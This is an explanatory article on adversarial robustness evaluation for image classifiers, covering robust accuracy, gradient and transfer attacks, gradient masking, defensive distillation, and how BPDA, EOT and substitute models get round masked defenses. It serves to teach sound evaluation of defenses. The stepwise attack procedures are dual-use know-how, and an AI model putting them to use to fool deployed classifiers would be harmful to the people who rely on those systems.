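# Transfer attacks as a test of adversarial defenses

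## Adversarial examples, attacks and what a robustness score measures

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The usual case is an image classifier. It labels a photograph "cat", an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier then labels the photograph "truck". More than a decade of research has not solved the problem. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still describe neural networks as far less robust than human vision.

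A defense is any change to a classifier, its training or its handling of inputs that aims to stop such attacks. Researchers test a defense by attacking it. In a transfer attack, they build the misleading inputs on another model and then try them on the defended one. This is usually a weaker test than an attack with full access to the defended model, because the attacker never looks inside the target. When the transfer attack is stronger, the full-access attack is probably flawed, so evaluators now use the comparison to check their own measurements.

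### Robust accuracy

Take a classifier f and an image x with correct label y, where the image is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker may replace x with any image x′ that satisfies

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget. Most work uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the common budget is ε = 8/255, which means each of the 3,072 numbers in an image may change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The permitted images form the ε-ball around x, and any x′ in that ball with f(x′) ≠ y is an adversarial example.

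Robust accuracy is the share of test images whose ε-ball contains no adversarial example. Over N test images,

robust accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ min 1[f(x′) = yᵢ], with the minimum over all x′ in the ε-ball around xᵢ

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum makes this a worst case: one bad point anywhere in the ball costs the model the whole image. Since x lies in its own ball, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the ordinary accuracy on unaltered images.

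Real attackers do not have to keep their perturbations within a norm bound. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the norm-bounded setting highly limited but defend it as a test bed, arguing that it is precise and that a model that fails there will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

All figures below are robust accuracies, converted where a paper reports error rates. The error rate is 100% minus the robust accuracy, so a robust accuracy of 45.8% is an error rate of 54.2%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) computes attack success rate, by contrast, over only the images the model classified correctly before the attack, when the attack is untargeted. If a model's accuracy falls from 87.3% to 45.8%, the success rate is (87.3 − 45.8)/87.3, or about 47.5%.

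### Attacks that follow the gradient

A network's loss L(θ, x, y) measures how far its output for an input x is from the correct label y, where θ is the network's weights. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓL gives how quickly the loss rises or falls as the value of each pixel in x increases slightly.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, uses the gradient once:

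x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attack moves every pixel by the full budget, ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. The effect therefore grows with n even though no pixel moves by more than ε, and images have thousands of pixel values. This step is optimal against a two-class linear classifier, and it works against a deep network to the extent that the loss is close to linear within the budget. When Goodfellow and his co-authors attacked a network trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, it classified only 10.6% of the altered images correctly.

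Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π moves the result to the nearest point in the ε-ball. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each pixel value to within ε of the original. The search normally starts at a random point in the ball, and an attacker can restart it any number of times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with far higher loss might exist. Their evidence came from ordinary networks and from networks they had trained on PGD examples. It does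 not apply to a defense that leaves the model with unhelpful gradients, a condition called gradient masking.

FGSM and PGD are both white-box attacks when the attacker runs them on the defended model itself, because they need its weights.

### Attacks without the model's weights

A black-box attacker has no access to the target's weights or gradients, but can use a transfer attack, which runs FGSM, PGD or a similar method on a source model and submits the resulting images unchanged to the target. In 2014, Goodfellow and his co-authors tested transfer between an ordinary network and one with adversarial training, meaning that its training data included adversarial examples. The ordinary network had 59.1% accuracy on images crafted on the adversarially trained network, compared with 10.6% when an ordinary network was attacked directly. The adversarially trained network had 80.4% accuracy on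 images crafted on the ordinary network and 82.1% under direct attack, so the transfer attack was slightly stronger in this direction.

Mądry and colleagues published a fuller set of results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, all at a budget of 8 steps on the 0–255 scale:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| White-box FGSM | 56.1% |
| White-box PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
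| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| Transfer, PGD on an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| Transfer, PGD on a copy trained only on natural images | 86.0% |

As expected, the iterative attack is stronger than the single-step attack, and white-box attacks are stronger than transfer attacks. The last two rows also show how much a transfer attack depends on its source model.

The other black-box option is the query attack, in which the attacker sends inputs to the target and observes its outputs. If the target returns scores for each class, the attacker can estimate a gradient from them. SPSA, the method that Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, picks a random direction v whose entries are all +1 or −1, queries the model at x + δv and x − δv for some small δ, and divides the difference between the two losses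 by 2δ to get the slope along v. Averaging over many random directions gives an approximate gradient, and the attacker then steps and projects much as in PGD. Because δ has a definite size, the estimate can pick up changes in the loss that the exact gradient at x would miss. Other query attacks need only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack, for example, moves along the border between inputs the model labels correctly and inputs it does not. Query attacks can require many queries. Carlini and colleagues regard more than 100,000 as not unusual, whereas white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps.

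*Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, lists several competing explanations for why an image crafted against one network can fool another, most of which hold that the models have learned similar things. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes transfer to patterns in the data that predict the label well but break under tiny changes, and that networks trained on similar data all pick up. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the directions in which models are vulnerable and found that two models share a large part of them, though they also constructed cases where transfer does not occur. The similarity also has limits in practice. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), simple PGD examples transferred better among adversarially trained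 classifiers than between those and ordinary ones.

### Threat models and adaptive attacks

A robust accuracy means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, permitted actions and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any wrong label or one particular wrong label. The permitted actions are normally defined by a norm and a budget, the largest change allowed under that norm. Carlini and colleagues say attacks must also stay within the defense's threat model. If a defense claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of size 1.5, an attack that needs another kind of change may be useful research, but it does not disprove the claim.

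Evaluators assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that dates to 1883. A design is hard to keep secret and hard to replace once it leaks. A defender may still hold back something like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Randomness drawn afresh for each input meets this standard. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a fixed random vector added to every output, which fails the standard because an attacker who knows what the output should be can recover the vector by subtraction.

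Assuming that the attacker has the weights is useful in practice because such an attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including running query attacks on a private copy of the model. Robustness against every white-box attacker therefore implies robustness against black-box attackers, but not the reverse.

A white-box attack can still be a poor test of a defense. Someone who runs a standard PGD implementation with default settings on a new defense has carried out a white-box attack, but those settings date from older models and may suit the new one badly. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. The attacker might use a different loss function, a substitute for a component that has no useful gradient, or a new search method. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important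 part of any defense paper and think evaluation against non-adaptive attacks is of very limited use.

### Why every measured score is an upper bound

Evaluators can't check every point in an ε-ball, and *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes calculating a given network's exact worst case over an ℓ∞ ball as computationally intractable. They instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly.

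An attack that succeeds on an image gives the evaluator an adversarial example, but a failed attack doesn't show that none exists, because, as Goodfellow (2018) points out in *New CleverHans Feature*, a different attack might still fool the model on the same image. The images on which an attack succeeds are therefore a subset of those on which some permitted change could fool the model, so measured robust accuracy either equals or overstates the true value on the same test images.

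A random test set gives an unbiased estimate of a model's ordinary error on new data, and a bigger test set gives a better estimate. But Uesato and colleagues show that the loss measured with one attack is biased in a single direction, towards making the model look safer. Reducing this bias takes a stronger attack, not more test images. The error can be very large. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing with FGSM alone. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget above 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle, and no classifier can recover the label from that.

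Suppose now that an evaluator runs three attacks on ten images, all of which the model classifies correctly when left alone:

| Attack | Images it flips | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 70% |
| C | 4, 6 | 80% |
| Any of the three | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |

A paper that listed the first three rows and stopped might leave the impression of a model that holds up rather well. Taking the lowest, 60%, is better, but it still credits the model with images 5 and 6, for which the evaluator already has working adversarial examples. The right score is 40%: an image counts as robust only if every attack on it failed. For a set of attacks A, where a(xᵢ) is the image that attack a produces from xᵢ, this per-example worst case is

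(1/N) Σᵢ min 1[f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ], with the minimum over all attacks a in A

The score is defined like robust accuracy, except that it covers only the few points the attacks tried rather than the whole ball, so it remains an upper bound on robust accuracy. A fourth attack might flip the predictions on images 7 and 8, which would lower the score to 20%.

In theory, the lowest single-attack score can exceed the per-example score by almost 100 percentage points. Goodfellow imagines n attacks on n images, where each attack causes a different image to be misclassified. With a thousand attacks and a thousand images, robust accuracy is 99.9% under any one attack and zero under all of them combined. Carlini and colleagues also recommend per-example scoring, but they observe that in practice the score under the strongest single attack is often very close to the per-example score.

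*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) presents AutoAttack, which combines two variants of PGD, another white-box attack called FAB, and Square Attack, a query attack based on random search. It counts an image as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, the strongest single attack reduced accuracy to 44.28% and the combination to 44.04%. The single attacks gave very different results for a defense that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020. FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unmodified images, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44% and the combination to 18.50%. The original paper had reported 52.4%. For this defense, the choice of attacks affected measured accuracy far more than the way of combining them.

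That defense was not unusual. AutoAttack produced a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) says that stronger attacks later broke almost all published norm-bounded defenses.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no permitted change to a given image can flip the model's prediction. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison, certification guaranteed a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. Few defenses allow bounds this tight. Carlini and colleagues note that verification is often computationally intractable even for networks of modest size. When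 it is intractable, the evaluator has only the upper bound from attacks and cannot directly tell how far it is above the true value.

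## How gradient masking stops an attack without removing the vulnerability

When the gradient at an image is zero, random or misleading, PGD stays where it started or moves in an unhelpful direction, and the evaluator counts the image as robust even if there is an adversarial example nearby. An attacker who finds that example another way can still use it.

### A classifier behind a staircase

A single pixel is enough to show this. Let x be a brightness between 0 and 1, and let a smooth classifier compute the probability that x is "bright" as

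p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5)))

It outputs "bright" when p is at least 0.5, which happens when x is at least 0.5, and "dark" otherwise. Suppose x = 0.46, the correct label is "dark", and the budget is ε = 0.06, so the attacker may pick any value from 0.40 to 0.52. The loss for the label "dark" is −log(1 − p(x)), and its slope is 20·p(x). At x = 0.46, p is 0.31 and the slope is 6.2. Because the slope is positive, PGD with a step size of 0.02 moves x up to 0.48, 0.50 and then 0.52, where p is 0.60 and the output is "bright".

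Now the defender puts a quantizer in front of the classifier, a function that moves every value to the middle of a band 0.1 wide:

q(x) = (⌊10x⌋ + 0.5) / 10, for x below 1

The graph of q looks like a staircase. It turns every x from 0.40 to just under 0.50 into 0.45, so the defended classifier p(q(x)) outputs 0.27 for all of them. By the chain rule, the slope of its loss is the slope of the original loss at q(x) times the slope of q at x, which is 5.4 × 0 = 0. PGD moves x according to the sign of this slope, which is also zero, so an attack that starts at 0.46 stays there however many steps it takes.

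The value 0.52, which the attacker found on the smooth classifier, also fools the defended one. The quantizer turns it into 0.55, which raises p to 0.73 and makes the defended classifier more confident in the wrong answer than the undefended one was. The smallest change that flips the label is 0.04 with or without the quantizer, so for this image the quantizer made PGD fail without making the classifier any harder to fool.

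The transfer attack succeeded because it didn't need the target's gradient. Its success depended only on the label the target gave the finished image. A gradient describes the loss immediately around a point, so it can be zero even when an adversarial example exists some distance away. The quantizer flattened the loss almost everywhere but left the boundary between "dark" and "bright" at 0.5. If the defender had moved the boundary to 0.55 instead, 0.52 would have failed and this image would no longer have been vulnerable, because no permitted value would have flipped its label.

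With one pixel, trying random starting points would also have worked, because each point in the permitted range has a one in six chance of landing between 0.50 and 0.52. But in an image with thousands of pixel values, the adversarial part of the ε-ball can be so small that random starts almost never hit it.

### Where the term comes from

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, credit the term "gradient masking" to Nicolas Papernot and his co-authors, who used it in work on black-box attacks released in 2016 and revised in 2017. Papernot's group gave the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an image the label of the most similar training images and so has no gradient for an attacker to follow. An attacker can still build a smoothed version of the classifier, craft adversarial examples against that version and use them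 on the original.

Their own attack needed even less. The attacker sees only the labels that the target assigns and uses them to train a source model, which they called a substitute. In one run the attacker began with 150 images from the MNIST test set, and in another with 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. The procedure then ran as follows:

1. Submit the images to the target and record its labels.
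2. Train the substitute on those images and labels.
3. For each image, compute from the substitute how the score of the assigned label changes with each pixel, and move every pixel by 0.1 according to the sign of that change.
4. Add the new images to the set, which doubles it, and go back to the first step.

Six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400. The attacker then runs FGSM on the substitute and sends the results to the target.

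The researchers tried this on a network that MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, had trained for them on MNIST without revealing its design. With ε = 0.3, the MetaMind network correctly classified 15.76% of the altered images when the substitute's training data was built from test images, and 21.28% when it was built from the hand-drawn digits. The two substitutes correctly classified 81.20% and 67.00% of ordinary digits, compared with 94.97% for the target. So a source model can be much less accurate than its target and still produce examples that the target misclassifies.

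Papernot and his co-authors then turned the method on two defenses. For adversarial training, they first tried an approximation on Google's prediction service, which did not let them generate adversarial examples at every training step. That model failed completely, with 0% accuracy on transferred images. For a proper test they trained an MNIST network on their own machine and fed it fresh FGSM examples after each batch of ordinary images. They then attacked it with FGSM, once on the network itself and once on a substitute. Converted from their error rates, the robust accuracies were:

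| ε in training | ε in the attack | FGSM on the network itself | FGSM transferred from the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 89.88% | 61.46% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 56.71% | 28.75% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 99.09% | 98.69% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 70.44% | 89.70% |

Against the network trained with ε = 0.15, the transfer attack was by far the stronger of the two attacks. In the worst case, the network misclassified 71.25% of the transferred images. The group concluded that training against small perturbations masks the gradient, while training against larger ones stops the black-box attack.

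The first half of that conclusion is based on a fair comparison, since both attacks had the same budget in each row. But the 71.25% comes from an attack with ε = 0.4, more than twice the value used in training, and the group reported no attack at 0.15. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes the result as evasion by perturbations larger than those used in training. The second half has weaker support because the direct attack was a single gradient step. The scores near 99% show only that one FGSM step and one substitute failed, and a stronger attack might have succeeded.

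### Defensive distillation

The other defense, defensive distillation, changes how a classifier turns its class scores into probabilities. A network's last layer, the softmax, takes the scores z₁, z₂, …, which go by the name of logits, and computes

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature, normally 1. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, set out the procedure. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, then trains a second at the same temperature, with the first network's output probabilities as its labels. For deployment, the defender sets the second network's temperature back to 1, which makes its predictions more confident.

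Papernot's group distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The defense worked when they ran FGSM directly on the distilled networks, but adversarial examples made on an undistilled substitute succeeded at every temperature. They suspected that distillation shrinks the gradients near the training images, and the substitute still had gradients that FGSM could use.

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains that training at T = 100 makes a network's logits about 100 times larger, because the softmax divides every logit by 100 and the network learns to compensate. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one. At deployment, the softmax no longer divides the logits by 100.

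Suppose the correct class's logit leads the runner-up's by 10 after division by T = 100, and therefore by 1,000 before it. At T = 1, the runner-up's probability is about e^(−1000). The smallest positive number that a standard 32-bit format can hold is about e^(−103), so the computer stores zero. The slope of the usual training loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. When the stored probabilities are exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, all these slopes are zero, and so is the computed gradient with respect to the pixels.

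An attacker can undo this by dividing the logits by T again, inside the attack only. The lead is then 10, the runner-up's probability is about 0.000045, and the gradient returns. The division does not change which logit is largest, so the decision boundary stays the same. Papernot and his co-authors had tested distillation with an attack that alters only a few pixels, and at T = 100 the defense cut that attack's success rate to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner built the division by T and two smaller changes into an attack of the same type. Against distillation, their attack forced 96.4% of images into a wrong class chosen beforehand and changed about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. Distillation therefore looks worse than no defense, but Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack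 to distilled networks.

Their follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), went round the softmax altogether. For a target class t, it minimises the size of the change together with

max( max{zᵢ : i ≠ t} − z_t, −κ )

This term compares logits directly, so saturated probabilities do not matter. With κ = 0, the attacker gains nothing more once the target class's logit matches the highest of the others. A higher κ rewards further increases until the target class leads by κ. The attack found adversarial examples for every image it tried on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, but they required larger changes than on ordinary networks. The average ℓ2 size rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The paper calls the added protection almost nil, which seems slightly too strong for the CIFAR-10 increase, although the defense still failed on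 every image.

The same work includes a test of whether raising the distillation temperature T makes a network harder to fool. In the original evaluation of distillation, the success rate of the few-pixel attack on MNIST fell from 91% to 0.5% as T rose from 1 to 100. Under the new ℓ2 attack, the average distance to an adversarial example was almost uncorrelated with temperature (a correlation of −0.05). Raising the temperature made the few-pixel attack less effective but left the network about as easy to fool.

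*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* also broke distillation by transfer, without using the distilled network's gradients. Examples that only just fool the source model often fail on another, so the attacker raises κ to get examples that the source misclassifies with high confidence. Nearly all examples transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks at κ = 20. Reaching 100% transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one required κ = 40.

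Dividing the logits by T should have made FGSM work against distilled networks too, but they still resisted it, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Rounding to zero is clearly a large part of how distillation stopped attacks, but at least for FGSM, another cause was involved.

### Obfuscated gradients and how attackers repair them

By 2018 most papers on new defenses reported results against iterative attacks such as PGD, and many of the defenses seemed to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, their name for gradient masking that results from a defense's design. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within each paper's threat model. They chose each attack according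 to what had gone wrong with the gradient.

A shattered gradient is missing or incorrect. The staircase quantizer produces one, and so do JPEG compression and thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. The repair is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network, a forward pass that produces the output and a backward pass that multiplies the slopes of the layers together. BPDA changes only the second:

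1. Find the layer or preprocessing step that has no useful slope.
2. Choose a smooth function that gives roughly the same output. For a preprocessor that returns nearly the image it received, the identity function will do.
3. Run the forward pass through the real defense.
4. On the backward pass, use the slope of the smooth function in place of the missing one.
5. Take a PGD step with the result and repeat, usually for more steps than normal, because each step is slightly off.

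In the staircase example, the attacker treats the quantizer as having a slope of 1 in the backward pass. At x = 0.46, the quantizer outputs 0.45, where the classifier's slope is 5.4, and PGD moves x to 0.48. The quantizer still outputs 0.45 there, so the slope is the same and PGD moves x to 0.50. The quantizer's output then jumps to 0.55, and the classifier outputs "bright". Using the identity function in the backward pass was also enough in practice for defenses that clean images by JPEG compression or by storing colours with fewer bits.

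The exact forward pass matters because an attacker who uses the smooth function in both passes is attacking a different model and hoping that the result carries over. This is a transfer attack, and Athalye and colleagues found it many times less effective than BPDA against one defense and completely ineffective against another. So even a source model that closely imitates the target may produce examples that the target classifies correctly.

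A gradient can also be shattered when every operation has a usable derivative. Ma and colleagues had proposed detecting adversarial images with a statistic called local intrinsic dimensionality, which depends on the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours. They tried to attack it by adding the statistic to the loss, but the attack never succeeded, because the gradient accounts only for distances to the current neighbours and other images become neighbours as the image moves. Athalye and colleagues instead crafted high-confidence examples on the classifier alone. These reduced its accuracy to 2% at ε = 0.015, and the detector passed 97% of them as normal. Ma and colleagues had not offered the statistic as a defense, but the case shows that a failed gradient attack can be weak evidence of robustness, since examples from the unprotected classifier worked unaltered.

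Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices at test time, such as how to resize the image or which parts of the network to switch off. The attacker knows the distribution of these choices but not the draw the defender will make. Suppose raising one pixel's value increases the loss by one unit in 60% of draws and lowers it by one unit in the other 40%. The average slope is +0.2, so the attacker should raise the value, but a gradient from a single draw points the wrong way 40% of the time.

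Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the single draw with an average. If t is a random transformation from a distribution 𝒯, the attacker tries to change the average output E[f(t(x))], and since

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

it is enough to draw several transformations at each step, compute a gradient for each, average them and move. With 100 draws, the average in the example above fails to point the right way less than 3% of the time. Real defenses can require far fewer draws. Against stochastic activation pruning, which zeroes some of a network's internal values at random, ten per step were enough to bring accuracy down to 0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. The defense's own authors had tested it with a single gradient step.

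Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a long calculation on the image before classifying it, typically a loop in which each round starts from the result of the last. By the chain rule, the gradient through the loop is the product of the slopes of all the rounds. Fifty rounds with a slope of 0.5 each give a gradient of about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty with a slope of 1.5 give one of more than 600 million, neither of which PGD can use.

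An attacker can fix this with reparameterization, which avoids differentiating through the loop. If the defended classifier is f(g(x)), where g is the loop, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g does not change, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then searches over z using gradients of f(h(z)), which does not contain g.

In a simple example, an image has two pixels, and a loop slowly moves them to the nearest pair of equal values. The function h(z) = (z, z) produces only equal pairs, which the loop leaves unchanged. The attacker varies z, keeping (z, z) within ε of the original image, until the classifier gives a wrong answer for the pair, and then submits it.

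Reparameterization depends on g doing exactly what the attacker assumes. Defense-GAN, a purification defense, replaces each image with the closest one an image generator can produce, but its search is inexact and shifts even images the generator made. Reparameterization would have beaten a perfect version of the defense every time, but it failed on the real one. BPDA then succeeded on only 45% of images, which made Defense-GAN the only partial break among the seven defenses.

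### Masking that a network learns

A defense can obfuscate gradients whether or not its designer intended it to. Many of the ICLR defenses inherently broke gradient descent, though their designers had not meant them to. Defensive distillation has the same effect, since any network trained at a temperature of 100 and run at 1 will have inflated logits. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a more recent case, in which an attack on a purification defense that compresses images did about as well when random noise replaced the defense's gradient. This suggests that the real gradient carried little information.

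A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training, even if nothing in its design would mask them. Single-step adversarial training can cause this, because the network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by making the single-step attack weaker. Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss of such a network curves sharply around each image, so the gradient there is a poor guide to the loss further out. The gradient was larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 compared with 0.10), so an evaluator who checks only for gradients near zero would miss this kind of masking.

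Gradient masking can also occur in models that have no defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) trained image classifiers on voting data and found that two architectures returned gradients of zero under attack. The networks were often so confident that they gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. The paper traces the zero gradients to floating-point arithmetic, much as with distillation. Changing the loss function fixed the problem. Taken at face value, the first scores would have made these undefended classifiers seem robust.

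When a defense's design causes the masking, one component is usually responsible, and an attacker can get around it with BPDA, EOT or reparameterization. Learned masking is spread through the weights, so there may be no component to replace. Tramèr and colleagues got past it by taking a small random step away from the image before computing the gradient, and also by transferring examples from undefended models.

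An attacker can also train a source model on the defended model's outputs without first working out what is wrong with its gradients. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) add random noise of several strengths to the images they want to attack, record the target's logits for each noisy copy, and train a substitute to reproduce them. The logits change even when the label does not, so the substitute still learns which directions lower the correct class's score. The substitute is differentiable even if the target is not, so an ordinary iterative attack works on it. The method fooled two defenses that aim to classify altered images correctly and two that aim to detect them. It also produced adversarial examples that two other black-box attacks had missed, including Papernot's substitute attack using only labels. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that testing a masked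 defense only with those weaker attacks gives a false sense of security.

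## What follows when a transfer attack beats a white-box attack

The reason the gradient failed was already clear for the staircase classifier and defensive distillation. An evaluator with a new defense starts from the attack results and has to work out what they imply. In a reversal, the transfer attack succeeds more often than the white-box attack on the same model, inputs and budget, so the measured robust accuracy is lower under the transfer attack.

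### What a reversal proves

The argument starts from what each attacker can do. To "break" an image here means to make the target misclassify it.

1. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. They can craft examples on a source model and submit them without ever using the target's weights.
2. The strongest white-box attack therefore breaks at least as many images as any transfer attack.
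3. The evaluator's white-box attack broke fewer images than their transfer attack.
4. The evaluator's white-box attack was therefore not the strongest one.

In symbols, let W be the set of attacks open to the white-box attacker, w the white-box attack that the evaluator ran, t the transfer attack, and R(a) the robust accuracy under an attack a. Because t belongs to W,

min R(a) ≤ R(t) < R(w), with the minimum over all attacks a in W

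If a model has 60% accuracy under PGD and 50% under a transfer attack on the same images, its true robust accuracy on those images is at most 50%, and PGD overstated it by at least 10 percentage points. This much follows without any assumption about gradients.

Athalye and colleagues base the comparison on the same inclusion, describing the black-box threat model as a strict subset of the white-box one. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) repeats the point and adds that white-box attacks should outperform black-box ones. Carlini and colleagues write that they should perform strictly better. That is more than the argument supports, because a larger set of options guarantees only that the best available result is at least as good, so a tie is possible. The inclusion also applies to the attackers' full sets of options, so any single white-box attack may still lose to a transfer attack.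 PGD on the target, for example, does not include the transfer attack as a special case and is not guaranteed to find the same adversarial examples.

The first step holds only if the white-box attacker also has the black-box attacker's other resources. Someone who has the target's weights but no training images may be unable to train the source model. Computing time could matter too, though Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations. Most evaluations meet this condition automatically because the same person runs both attacks on the same machine.

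### Why masking does not follow automatically

A transfer attack that beats a white-box attack shows that a better attack exists, but evaluators usually also want to know whether the defense has masked its gradients. The result is only evidence of masking. Athalye and colleagues observe that black-box attacks often do better than white-box ones when a defense obfuscates gradients, but the same result can have other causes, such as a white-box attack with too few steps or a mistake in its code.

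When a transfer attack beats a white-box attack, the reversal is stronger evidence of gradient masking if evaluators ran the white-box attack carefully. Suppose 30 of 100 new defenses mask their gradients, and reversals appear in 24 of those 30. If evaluators run their white-box attacks carefully, perhaps 7 of the other 70 also show a reversal, so masking accounts for 24 of 31 reversals, or 77%. If they are careless and 28 of the 70 show one, masking accounts for only 24 of 52, or 46%.

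Carlini and colleagues write that the result "often indicates" masking, and Athalye and colleagues warn that their list of signs may not fit every case. Other papers omit such qualifications. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), which proposes a training method, includes the comparison among its checks on the grounds that a stronger black-box attack indicates both a weak white-box attack and obfuscated gradients. The result does show that the white-box attack was weak, but separate evidence is needed to show that the gradients are obfuscated.

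### When two scores are comparable

The deduction fails if the white-box attacker was not allowed to submit the transferred images, or if the two scores measure different things.

The most obvious explanation is that the transfer attack had a larger budget. A transfer attack with ε = 16/255 may well beat PGD with ε = 8/255, but PGD was not allowed to change the images that much. Budgets can also differ by accident. Some networks take pixel values between 0 and 1 and others between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide. A change of 0.03 on the wider scale is only 0.015 on the narrower one, so an evaluator who uses the same number for both halves one attack's budget.

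Both attacks should also be run on the same images, because some images are easier to attack successfully than others. Scores in the same table can come from different sets of images. For example, Tramèr and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but accuracy under attack on 10,000 images chosen randomly from that set.

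Papers also differ on what counts as a success. Carlini and colleagues note that many require the model to have classified the original image correctly, while some accept any change of label. An evaluator who compared one attack's error rate with the other's success rate could make the transfer attack look stronger when it isn't. The same could happen if only one attack were targeted, meaning that it succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong label, or if only one were scored by top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses.

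Preprocessing can also differ between the two attacks. If an evaluator saves the transferred images as ordinary image files but keeps the white-box images in memory at full precision, rounding may undo small changes in the transferred images only. Many defenses include their own preprocessing step, and an evaluator who attacks only the classifier behind it has not attacked the defended model. Carlini and colleagues ask that attacks have access to the full defense, from input to output.

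The two attacks do not need to use the same algorithm, since the white-box attacker could have used either. But the result is easier to interpret if they do, because when the steps, budget and loss function are the same, the only difference is which network the gradient comes from.

### How large a gap has to be

Test images are a sample, so a small gap between the transfer and white-box attacks might not reappear on new ones. Tramèr and colleagues trained an ImageNet network, IRv2-adv-ens, partly on examples transferred from other networks. On 10,000 images, its robust accuracy was 74.0% under a single-step white-box attack and 73.0% under the strongest of 20 transfer attacks.

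The standard error of a proportion p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 0.44 percentage points for each score. If the two scores came from separate samples of 10,000, the standard error of their difference would be √(0.44² + 0.44²), or about 0.62 points. The 95% margin would then be about ±1.2 points, so the 1.0-point gap could be due to sampling error alone.

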